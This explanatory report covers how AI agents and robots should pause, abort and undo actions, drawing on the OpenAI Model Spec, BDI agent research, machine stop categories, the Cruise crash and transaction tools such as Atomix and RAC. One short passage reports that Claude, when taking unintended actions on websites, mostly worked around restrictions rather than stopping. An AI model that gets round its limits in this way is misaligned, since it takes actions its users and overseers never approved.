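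OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the principle on controlling side effects had moved from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to "user" level. A user can now explicitly set it aside.

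A related root-level rule says that the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This matters when the world changes in an odd way, because an agent that sees a price jump tenfold might conclude that it is in a simulation and that a mistake would do no harm.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also describes an example from the new version, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details on an invoice have changed. The supplier may have switched banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. Asking delays the payment a little, while money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good, so pausing is clearly the best choice here.

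### Changes nobody foresaw, and when to ask

The advice to speak up early applies only to concerns the agent could have had early. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a similar limit in OpenAI's guidance that models should account for the "foreseeable consequences" of their actions. Neither settles what an agent should do about a surprise. A surgeon who opens a patient and finds that a tumour has spread too far to remove may be right to close the wound and stop, but should not start an operation with doubts and then abandon it.

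However, an agent can foresee many kinds of surprise, even if it can't predict the details. For example, the price of fund B might move between the sale of A and the purchase of B. The agent can ask the investor beforehand, "If B rises by more than 2% after I sell A, should I still buy it or keep the cash?" The question is easy to answer then, and the investor isn't losing money while thinking about it.

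The reason behind the surgeon example still applies when no one anticipated the change, because half-done states are often harmful. The agent should therefore count the harm of stopping, but that harm alone doesn't show that finishing is better. When finishing would seriously hurt someone, the agent should stop even if that leaves a mess.

Asking the user helps only if the answer could change what the agent does. If the pricing agent would restore the old prices whatever the manager replied, it gains nothing by asking. The best questions are about things the agent can't look up, such as whether the investor minds a higher price more than a delay. If a fact is in a database, the agent should look it up there instead of asking.

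An agent that asks a person what to do also needs the answer in time. A robot holding a hot pan can't wait ten minutes for someone to read a message, so it should put the pan down safely before it asks. To help the person decide quickly, the agent should say what it has already done, what has changed and what will happen if no one replies. For example, an agent updating prices could write, "I have changed 500 of 1,000 prices, and the list may be out of date. Unless you object, I will restore the old prices at 3 p.m."

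### A changed world does not widen the agent's authority

These comparisons apply only to actions the agent is allowed to take. Suppose the investor approved buying fund B at up to $50.50, and the price is now $55. Fund C may look like an excellent substitute, but the investor never approved it, so the agent can recommend C but must wait for an answer before buying it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines allows no exceptions, even when an action outside the agreed scope seems to be in the user's best interest.

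A change can easily push an agent to ignore such limits, because the permitted route may no longer work. Mowshowitz notes that the latest version also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases where Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

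An agent can also lose some of its authority midway through an action. If the manager withdraws permission to change prices when the agent is halfway through, the agent can't finish, however small the expected loss from finishing. Restoring the old prices may also be forbidden, since that is a price change too. In the fund example, permission to sell A and buy B does not include permission to buy A back.

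The person who sets the task can prevent this by also approving the actions needed to stop or undo it. For example, the manager could let the agent restore any price it changed in the past hour, even after its permission to make new changes has ended. A robot likewise needs standing permission to put down whatever it is holding.

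## How to pause or abort safely

Suppose the folder agent has copied 600 of 1,000 files to the new disk when its user tells it to stop. If it halts immediately, it leaves a partial copy, and other programs may wait forever for a lock the agent never released. The agent has to clean up before it stops, and how it does so depends on whether it will resume the job.

### Clean-up steps

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015) worked out these steps for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*. These programs, which are based on Bratman's ideas about settled intentions, have beliefs, goals and a library of plans for reaching the goals. A plan can contain smaller goals with plans of their own, so the agent's current work forms a tree of goals and plans.

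An agent *drops* a goal if it stops work and does nothing more. It *aborts* a goal if it stops and runs a clean-up procedure, and *suspends* it if it does the same but may resume later. Clean-up can matter even for a suspension. In an example from Harland and colleagues, an assistant program has asked Alice's manager to clear a paper for publication. When Alice puts the paper on hold, the program has to withdraw the request, because company policy allows clearance only for active work. When she resumes work on it, the program sends a new request. None of the six agent platforms the researchers compared let a developer attach clean-up steps to a suspension.

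In their design, the developer can write three procedures for each plan, one each for suspending, resuming and aborting. For the folder agent, they might be:

| Plan | Suspend | Resume | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the folder | Put up a notice that the move is unfinished | Check that the user still wants the move, then remove the notice | Remove any notice, eject the new disk and tell the user where the files are |
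| Copy the files | Save a list of finished copies and the version of each original, then release the lock | Take the lock again and recopy any file that has changed | Remove the copies, if all the originals still exist |

To suspend the move, the agent first marks the whole tree as inactive so that no new step starts. It then runs the suspend procedures from the top down, because a higher plan may determine what happens to the plans below it. For example, the upper procedure might abort the copying and start again later if the agent has copied only two files, but let the plan finish if only two files remain.

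In an abort, lower plans clean up before the plans above them. If the upper plan ejected the new disk first, the copying plan could no longer delete its copies from that disk.

In both cases, Harland and colleagues let any single action finish. This is reasonable for a small file, but a 200-gigabyte video takes over half an hour to copy at 100 megabytes a second. If the agent needs to be able to stop promptly, the developer has to split such a copy into smaller actions.

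The abort procedure also has to depend on how far the plan has got, which is why the one above removes the copies only if all the originals still exist. The next section covers how to reverse completed steps. If the agent aborts a suspended move, it has already released the lock and must not try to release it again.

Harland and colleagues assume that clean-up never fails and always ends. They acknowledge that it may fail in reality, and their agent then stops cleaning up. For the folder agent, that could mean leaving 300 copies on a disk that someone unplugged. A better procedure would at least record what remains and tell the user.

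*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes an earlier design that also makes the clean-up after an abort uninterruptible. This prevents a second command from leaving the clean-up half done, but a user who sees the agent removing the wrong files can't stop it. Clean-up that deletes or sends anything should therefore consist of short steps, with a chance to halt between them.

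### What to recheck before resuming

By default, a suspended plan resumes where it stopped. Harland and colleagues distinguish pre-conditions, which have to be true only when the agent selects the plan, from in-conditions, which have to stay true throughout. "The new disk is empty" could be a pre-condition of the move, since the agent makes it false by copying the first file. "The new disk is connected" and "the user permits the move" are in-conditions.

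If an in-condition has become false, the agent by default aborts the plan and looks for another way to reach the same goal. That would be excessive if a colleague had edited one of the 600 copied files. The developer can instead handle such changes in the resume procedure, which may repair the plan. The folder agent compares each original with the version on its list and copies the edited file again, so that the edit isn't lost when the agent deletes the originals.

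Even if all the conditions hold, the agent should consider whether the goal is still worth pursuing. Thangarajah and colleagues give a goal four possible states:

- *Pending*: the agent has taken on the goal but not started work.
- *Active*: the agent is working on it.
- *Suspended*: the agent has paused it and may reconsider it later.
- *Waiting*: the agent is watching a condition that it has to maintain, such as a charged battery, and will act if the condition fails or is about to.

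A suspended goal can't return to a more advanced state than the one it left. If the agent suspended a goal before starting on it, the goal goes back to pending, not straight to active.

In one example, a rescue robot suspends its search of a crash site to help carry a survivor. Afterwards, it has 30 minutes of battery left and needs at least 15 to reach the place where it would resume the search. The reason for suspending the search is gone, but the robot recharges before resuming it.

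### What a pause uses up

Several things can run out while an agent waits, including the robot's battery and the time limit on a lock. The folder agent releases its lock before a planned pause so that it doesn't hold up others, but it may not be able to do so before an unplanned one.

Many systems use locks that expire, so that a crashed program can't block others forever. But if the agent's computer goes to sleep, the lock can expire and another program can take it. When the computer wakes, the agent may carry on writing as if it still had the lock. A common commit guard against this is to number locks in the order they are granted and have the storage system reject any write with a lower number than the highest it has received.

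Permission to pay may expire too. AP2's sample permission lasts one hour. If the agent pauses for 70 minutes to ask about a delivery date, it can no longer pay and needs new permission. It should check the expiry time before it pauses. If ten minutes are left and the user usually takes an hour to reply, the agent can ask for a longer permission in the same message as its question.

Websites log out inactive users, often within minutes on a banking site. The agent can log in again, but the site may have emptied a half-completed form or changed the price. The agent needs to save what it entered before pausing, then reread the page after logging in instead of relying on its last screenshot.

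### When a cancellation arrives too late

An agent often has to stop work that another program is doing for it. Say it has asked a payment service to pay £80 and then learns that the order is already settled. It sends a cancellation, but the service may have paid before the message arrives.

Suppose a message takes 0.1 seconds each way and the service takes 2 seconds to process a payment. The agent waits 2.2 seconds for an answer, but a cancellation works only if the agent sends it in the first 2 seconds. If the agent cancels at a random moment during the wait, there is a 9% chance that the service will finish before the cancellation arrives. If the payment takes only 0.2 seconds to process, the chance is 50%. In practice, the risk of cancelling too late is higher, because the money may leave before the service finishes.

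The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (July 2026) allows for a cancellation that arrives after the work has finished. A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free any resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or can't cancel that kind of work. The agent's software should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the request.

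An agent that follows these rules still doesn't know whether the payment went through. The server may have stopped in time, paid before the cancellation arrived, or been unable to stop. The agent gets no confirmation in any of these cases, and the late response it should ignore may be the payment receipt.

The same uncertainty can arise when nobody has decided to cancel. The protocol recommends a time limit for every request, after which the agent's software should cancel it. A payment that takes 31 seconds under a 30-second limit could succeed after the agent has given up on it. When the agent is connected over the web, closing the response stream signals cancellation, and the server must treat any disconnection, including a lost Wi-Fi signal, as a cancellation.

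Even a server that accepts the cancellation may not stop the tool. The MCP Ruby SDK is a toolkit for building such servers, and its guide *Cancellation* explains that the toolkit doesn't forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check regularly whether the agent has cancelled. If the tool finishes after a cancellation, the server withholds the response. A payment tool that checks only before contacting the bank could therefore pay after the cancellation, and the agent would never receive the receipt.

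The agent should treat the outcome of a cancelled request as unknown, and check the authoritative state before it reports success or tries again. For example, if the agent cancels a payment request and the order still shows no payment, the request may still be running. If the payment has an expiry time, the agent can wait until the payment can no longer take effect and then check again. If the agent can't wait, any new payment needs a commit guard that blocks it if the old one has gone through.

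### Three ways to stop a machine

Unlike software, a moving machine needs time, space and often power to come to rest. The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains them in terms of a motor:

| Category | What happens to the motor | Effect on a robot arm carrying a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once, then coasts or stops under a mechanical brake | The arm may jerk and spill the coffee |
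| 1 | It slows to a standstill under control, then loses power | The arm stops smoothly, and its brakes then hold it |
| 2 | It slows to a standstill under control and keeps its power | The arm stands still with the cup, ready to carry on |

Cutting a machine's power can make it travel further than braking it with its motor would. A cart moving at 1 metre per second that friction slows by 0.5 metres per second each second coasts for a metre. If its motor slows it at four times that rate, it stops within 25 centimetres. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that the function that cuts a motor's turning force is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a motor.

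On an arm with several joints, a category 0 stop can also change the direction of movement. *A Glossaries*, part of a robot manual, explains that each joint may brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path. If the path was clear of the table edge, the arm may hit the edge in a category 0 stop but not in a category 1 stop.

However, a controlled stop needs a working controller and motor. If either has failed, cutting the power may be the only way to stop the machine. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency, while category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. A category 2 stop is closest to what this report calls a pause, but its drawback is that the machine stays powered and can still move.

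A robot can also resume at the wrong moment. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. The sensor worked correctly, but its signal didn't establish that nobody was in the way. If people may be near a robot, it should restart only on a separate command from someone who can see that the area is clear.

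### Always keeping a way to stop

A robot can stop safely only if it still has room to do so. Fail-safe trajectory planning ensures this by letting a robot or car start a movement only if it also has a verified manoeuvre to a safe state. Silvia Magdici and Matthias Althoff proposed such a planner for cars in 2016.

The planner works in short cycles of, for example, 0.2 seconds. In each cycle, it computes the robot's intended next movement and a manoeuvre that would lead from the end of that movement to a safe state. It checks both against everywhere people and vehicles could be by then. If the check succeeds, the robot makes the movement and stores the manoeuvre. If the check fails, or the planner runs out of time, the robot carries out the manoeuvre it stored in the previous cycle. The planner has already checked that manoeuvre, so the robot doesn't have to find one after something has gone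 wrong.

The stored manoeuvre limits how fast the robot can go. For example, suppose a robot is carrying coffee towards a blind corner 1 metre away. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second without spilling the coffee. At speed v, it needs 0.2v metres to react and v²/2 metres to brake, so it can stop before the corner if v is at most about 1.2 metres per second.

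That is enough if the only danger is a stationary obstacle at the corner. If a person might come round the corner at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must also leave room for the distance they walk while it is stopping, which lowers its speed limit to about 0.37 metres per second. The person could still walk into the robot after it has stopped, so the planner guarantees only that the robot will not be moving when they meet.

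The guarantee depends on the planner's assumptions. If someone runs round the corner at 4 metres per second, or the floor is wet, a manoeuvre that passed the check may be unsafe.

### When no manoeuvre can prevent a collision

A robot may reach a state, which includes its position and speed, from which every possible sequence of controls leads to a collision. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama named this an inevitable collision state in 2003. A verified manoeuvre to a safe state proves that the robot can still avoid a collision, provided that others behave as the planner assumed.

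An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how quickly the chance to stop can pass. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking alone if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. It was then 6.55 metres away and travelling at 18.4 miles per hour, or 8.2 metres per second. The public version blacks out the braking figures, but a delay of 0.28 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared fit the result:

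8.2 × 0.28 + 8.2²/(2 × 8) ≈ 6.5 metres.

With the same two assumptions, a later request would have had these effects:

| Braking request before contact | Distance left | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 s | 6.55 m | No impact |
| 0.50 s | about 4.2 m | about 14 mph |
| 0.25 s | about 2.1 m | about 19 mph |

The software actually sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour. The middle row shows why a car should brake even when it can't avoid a collision, since a slower impact usually does less harm. The calculation covers only braking, so to show that the collision was inevitable, Exponent would also have had to rule out steering around her.

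The pedestrian landed in the car's lane about 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, so the car would have had to react instantly to avoid her by braking at that point. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, in full view of the car's cameras. Exponent's braking figures leave about 2.1 of those seconds to recognise the danger, which suggests that the car could have avoided her, although Exponent concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first impact. Exponent estimates that human drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so many would have needed all 2.1 seconds or more.

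### How a safe manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact, with the pedestrian underneath it. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make accidents safer, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit by another. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software got the pedestrian's location wrong. According to Exponent, it didn't need to recognise her as a person, because it treated every unidentified object as one.

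Just before the impact, she was lying so low and close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact. This led to a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move even if the collision had been a side impact. But its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected its position as a place to stop. Exponent names the misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The car would probably have stayed still if the software had got either the type of collision or the lane position right.

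Other evidence could also have stopped the manoeuvre. The left side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the front left wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. At 5.8 seconds, a check for mechanical faults attributed a growing mismatch between the wheel speeds to a malfunction, and the car began to stop, ending the dragging. The system that handled collisions never registered that a person was there.

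Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman says the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible or that reaching the stop is safe.

The pull-over plan lacked what Harland and colleagues call an in-condition, in this case that nobody is under the car or touching it. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath, before it moves. Waiting briefly for remote staff would also have helped. They connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but one of them later recalled that it "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman suggests that criticism of driverless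 taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon.

Cruise supplied the data for both commissioned reports, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favorably as possible. That makes their findings against Cruise's software more credible, but their claims about what was unavoidable call for more caution.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It said that with the updated version, the car would have stayed where it was. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that the recall addressed the defect and that Cruise had ceased operations.

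After a car hits a person, staying still is a better default than moving, but it isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing may have to move within seconds, whether or not anyone has checked underneath it. Sensors under the car would let it check in that time. Relying on remote staff or waiting longer can't guarantee a check before the car has to move.

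## Undoing steps already taken

An agent that stops safely may still have to deal with what it has already done. Suppose an agent arranging a work trip for two people has booked a flight and a hotel, then finds that no rental cars are available. The travellers can't do the job without a car, but the flight and hotel will stay booked and paid for until the agent cancels them.

### What a database transaction guarantees

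Inside a single database, the database software undoes half-finished work by itself. A programmer groups several changes into a transaction, for which the database makes four guarantees, known by their initials as ACID:

- *Atomicity*: either all the changes take effect or none does.
- *Consistency*: the transaction leaves the data in line with the rules, such as a rule that no seat has two passengers.
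- *Isolation*: transactions that run at the same time don't interfere with each other. Under the strictest setting, the result is the same as if they had run one after another.
- *Durability*: once the transaction has committed, its changes survive a crash.

Say a transaction moves £80 from one account to another, and the computer crashes after taking the money out of the first account. Before changing the balance, the database wrote the old value to a log on disk. When the database restarts, it finds no record that the transaction committed, so it puts the old balance back. Isolation kept anyone from seeing the half-finished transfer in the meantime.

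A trip involves an airline, a hotel and a car company, each with its own database. A method called two-phase commit can extend atomicity across several databases. A coordinator first asks each one to prepare, which means locking the records involved and promising that it can complete its part. If all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to cancel. But every company would have to support the method and keep a seat or a room locked for an agent it doesn't control. If the coordinator crashed after the companies had promised, they would have to hold their locks until it came back. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't offer such a method.

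The agent therefore gets guarantees for each booking but not for the trip as a whole. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a weaker atomicity for agents, in which effects become visible only if the whole task succeeds, and otherwise the system rolls back or compensates for the effects it can. A hotel booking can't meet the visibility requirement, because the hotel sees it immediately.

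### Sagas

The sagas of Garcia-Molina and Salem, which split a long task into shorter transactions, give up isolation and keep a weaker form of atomicity. Each transaction T1, T2, …, Tn has a compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. If the saga fails after the first j transactions, their compensations run in reverse order:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Here is the trip as a saga that fails at the third step:

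| Step | Result | Cancellation fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| T1: book the flight for £300 | Booked | £0 |
| T2: book the hotel for £400 | Booked | £0 |
| T3: book the car | Fails, no cars available | £0 |
| C2: cancel the hotel | Cancelled for a £40 fee | £40 |
| C1: cancel the flight | Cancelled for a £60 fee | £100 |

The car needs no compensation because a failed transaction has no effects to undo. Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the agent had also paid for extra luggage, it should claim that money back before cancelling the flight, because it may not be able to afterwards. The hotel and the flight don't depend on each other, so the agent could first cancel whichever one has a fee that is about to rise.

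Compensation can't reverse every effect of a step, because others may have acted on it before it was undone. If the agent took the last hotel room, the hotel may have turned away another guest, and cancelling the booking doesn't bring that guest back. Marking a booking as provisional partly helps, because it tells others not to rely on it yet.

### Which steps should come first

The order of the steps affects how much an agent may have to undo. Suppose the car company charges nothing for a cancellation, and the chance that a booking fails is 2% for the flight, 5% for the hotel and 10% for the car, independently of each other. If the agent books the flight, then the hotel, then the car, the expected cancellation fees are

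0.98 × 0.05 × £60 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10 × £100 ≈ £12.25.

If it books the car first, then the hotel, then the flight, it pays a fee only when the flight fails after the other two have succeeded. The expected fees are then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.02 × £40 ≈ £0.68.

The second order starts with the booking that is most likely to fail and cheapest to cancel. An agent can't always use it, because the flight times may determine which nights the travellers need a room, and the fare may rise while the agent books everything else.

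The trip also shows why an agent should leave irreversible steps until last. Suppose it has to email a client with the date of the visit. If it sends the email before booking the car and the booking fails, it can only send a correction, and the client may already have rearranged a week of meetings. The agent can avoid this problem by sending the email after all three bookings have succeeded.

Any step that has to follow an irreversible one should be something the agent can repeat until it works, such as filing the receipts, because the agent can no longer go back. A task with two irreversible steps can still get stuck halfway if the first succeeds and the second fails for good. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software outside the services can't prevent this and can only limit the damage and report which step went through.

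### When the agent doesn't know whether a step worked

A saga depends on every step clearly succeeding or failing, but after a timeout the agent may not know which happened, as with the cancelled payment request. If the hotel doesn't reply and the agent sends the request again, it may book two rooms. If the agent assumes the booking failed and cancels only the flight, the travellers may pay for a room in a city they won't visit.

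The agent can most reliably find out whether a request went through by giving each request its own reference number and looking it up at the hotel. But many services offer no such lookup. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) explains that in that case a retry is safe only if the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

Booking a room isn't naturally idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so. The agent's software creates a unique code for the booking and sends it with the request. The hotel's server stores the code with the result. If another request arrives with the same code, the server returns the stored result instead of booking a second room.

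This works only if both sides handle the key carefully:

- The agent's software has to save the key before the first attempt. If it crashes without having saved the key, it will create a new one and may book again.
- Each intended booking needs its own key. If the travellers want two identical rooms, the agent needs two keys.
- The server has to store the key in the same transaction as the booking. If it makes the booking and crashes before storing the key, a retry will book another room.
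- Servers often delete old keys, so a retry after a week may count as a new request.

Compensations need keys too, or a repeated refund request may pay out twice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. A conventional program retries by sending exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently. If the software computes the key from the text of the request, "two adults, sea view" and "2 adults, room with sea view" produce different keys, and the server books both. The key should therefore be tied to the step in the plan, and ordinary software should store it, because a model could miscopy it, as some did with version numbers.

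### How Atomix holds back what it cannot undo

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, a layer of software between agents and their tools. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, about 17 lines of code. The adapter lists what the tool reads and changes, how to create its idempotency key, whether its effects are reversible and, if so, how to undo them. Atomix would handle the trip as follows:

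1. It opens a transaction and gives it a number, which fixes its place in the order of transactions.
2. The agent calls its tools. The reservations go ahead immediately, so the agent receives real confirmations. Atomix holds the email back and tells the agent that it is in a queue. It also holds back changes it can easily apply later, such as writes to local files.
3. When every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals the transaction, so that nobody can add to it.
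4. Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still affect the same resources, then checks that nothing the agent read has changed since. A developer can add further checks.
5. If everything is in order, the transaction commits. Atomix sends the email and accepts the reservations as final. Otherwise the transaction aborts, and Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

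The waiting in step 4 follows an exact rule. For each resource r, such as a customer's order, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. The orchestrator raises it to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A sealed transaction with number e may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

For example, transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 changes its delivery address. Transaction 8 is ready first, but the order's frontier is still 7, so it waits. When transaction 7 commits, the frontier rises to 8 and transaction 8 no longer has to wait. But transaction 8 read the order before the cancellation, so Atomix detects the new version, aborts transaction 8 and schedules a new attempt based on the cancelled order.

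The version check resembles a commit guard, but Atomix raises a version number only when one of its own transactions changes something, so the check misses a change that a hotel clerk makes directly to the booking. The agent also can't use the result of a step while that step is held back. A step that needs the receipt from a bank transfer, for example, has to go into a later transaction than the transfer.

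### What happened when tool calls failed

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 handle retail orders in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before doing anything, some took effect but lost their reply, and others timed out or ran twice. Compensations could fail as well. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unwanted effects behind. Each method faced 30 tasks at each fault rate, and 10 tasks without faults:

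| Method | No faults | 10% of calls | 30% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The 30% rate is a stress test, not a typical rate. At that rate, a task with ten tool calls has less than a 3% chance of avoiding every fault, so a method has to recover from nearly all of them. Atomix recovered far more often than saga compensation, but it succeeded in only one more run than the checkpoint method (17 against 16). A larger comparison, with 114 runs per method at the 10% rate, showed no clear difference between Atomix and the checkpoint method either. The researchers also wrote all the competing methods, so the results may not carry over to commercial products.

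Lost replies caused much of the damage. When they were the only fault, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs and the unprotected agent in 30%. When the only fault was that some calls ran twice, the unprotected agent did no worse than Atomix.

The researchers tested the methods on 500 runs in which something went wrong and an email should not have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails. The checkpoint method sent 200, because replaying the workflow sent emails again, and Saga compensation sent 400, because it acts only after an email has been sent. In a separate set of 500 runs, all the methods delivered every valid email.

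Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the irreversible email step in Atomix, 300 of the 500 emails were wrongly sent. Correct labels therefore matter as much as the mechanism, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that people who label tools quickly tend to be too lenient.

### Who decides how to undo a step

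Atomix requires developers to write the compensations. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write them. After a person approves a plan, the model generates a program to carry it out, including a compensation for every step. A separate validation agent checks the results, and a failure triggers the compensations in reverse order.

Chang and Geng report case studies rather than success rates. In one, a driver is bringing wedding guests from an airport when an accident triples all travel times to and from it. Without SagaLLM, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport at 1 p.m., although the driver had already collected the guests there. GPT-4o made similar errors. A model that loses track of what it has done can't reliably undo it, so SagaLLM keeps the history in a log outside the model. However, OpenAI's o1 found a workable plan without SagaLLM,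 which weakens the case as evidence for SagaLLM.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and fixed code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, fixed code goes back through the log and calls the opposite of each completed step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", using the confirmation number from the log. The developer or the tool's maker can specify these pairs in advance. Otherwise a language model has to find them, as it did in most of the tests.

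Perera and colleagues tested RAC against SagaLLM and two simpler agents. In one task, a machine in a factory schedule breaks down for good. In the other, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the first two. They ran each task three times with each of two models, and each cell gives the result with Gemini 2.5 Flash first and GPT-5.4 second:

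| Agent | Machine breaks down | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 2 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 / 0 of 3 |

RAC did best, but each cell had only three runs, and RAC failed the booking task every time with the stronger model. Even with Gemini, it made an average of 15 compensations in a task that should need two, probably because the agent kept booking and cancelling. The team didn't report results for this task with compensation pairs specified by a developer, which would have shown whether the model's choice of pairs caused the problem. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so its scores may not reflect the original system.

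SagaLLM's worst problem was inefficiency. When Perera and colleagues removed its limits on the machine task, it went through ten rounds of replanning, used 5 million tokens and performed 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it defaults to treating the tool as having no side effects, which is dangerous. No tool can unsend an email, for example, so RAC would treat a sent email as if nothing had happened. It would be safer to treat such a step as irreversible and tell the user about it.

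*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids most compensation by postponing the effects of a whole task. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end, fixed rules check everything together. If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the original files and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards everything it held back, so the model doesn't have to design a compensation for any of it. For actions that have already left the outbox, Cordon only keeps records to help with recovery.

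The researchers tested rollback by having scripts make five kinds of mistake, three times each, then undoing each mistake and trying to continue the work. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the work could continue in all 15 trials. The standard undo commands of Git, a tool that tracks versions of files, don't remove newly created files. They left a median of 73 differences from the original state, and the work couldn't continue in any trial. With a clean-up command added, Git succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials and failed in the three where the mistake had changed file permissions.

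In another test, Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows before they took effect, while checks based on existing defences stopped 14. This is evidence for checking a task before it commits, not for undoing it afterwards. The team designed both the workflows and the system, so other workflows could expose gaps in the rules.

### When the world has moved on

An exact restore can erase someone else's change to a database record, just as it can in a file. Suppose an account holds £500 and the agent takes out £80, which leaves £420. Someone else then pays in £100, so the balance is £520. If the agent undoes its step by setting the balance back to £500, it erases the £100 deposit. If it pays in £80 instead, the balance becomes £600, which is correct.

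This doesn't work for a value like a price, which the agent replaces instead of adding to. If the agent cut a price from £20 to £15 and a manager has since set it to £12, restoring £20 would overwrite the manager's price. The undo step therefore needs its own commit guard, so that it restores £20 only if the price is still £15.

Other people may also have acted on the result of a step. A traveller who saw the hotel confirmation may have bought a non-refundable concert ticket for that evening. The agent can cancel the hotel booking, but it may not know about the ticket. Before undoing a step that others could see, the agent should at least tell the people who received the result.

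A compensation can also fail, for example when the hotel's booking system is down and the agent can't cancel the room. RAC stops at the first failed compensation and reports an error, which here would leave the flight booked as well, even though the agent could still cancel it. A better procedure would cancel everything that doesn't depend on the failed step, keep retrying the hotel with the same idempotency key, and alert a person while cancellation is still free or cheap. Atomix marks such steps as unresolved and reports them to its operator.

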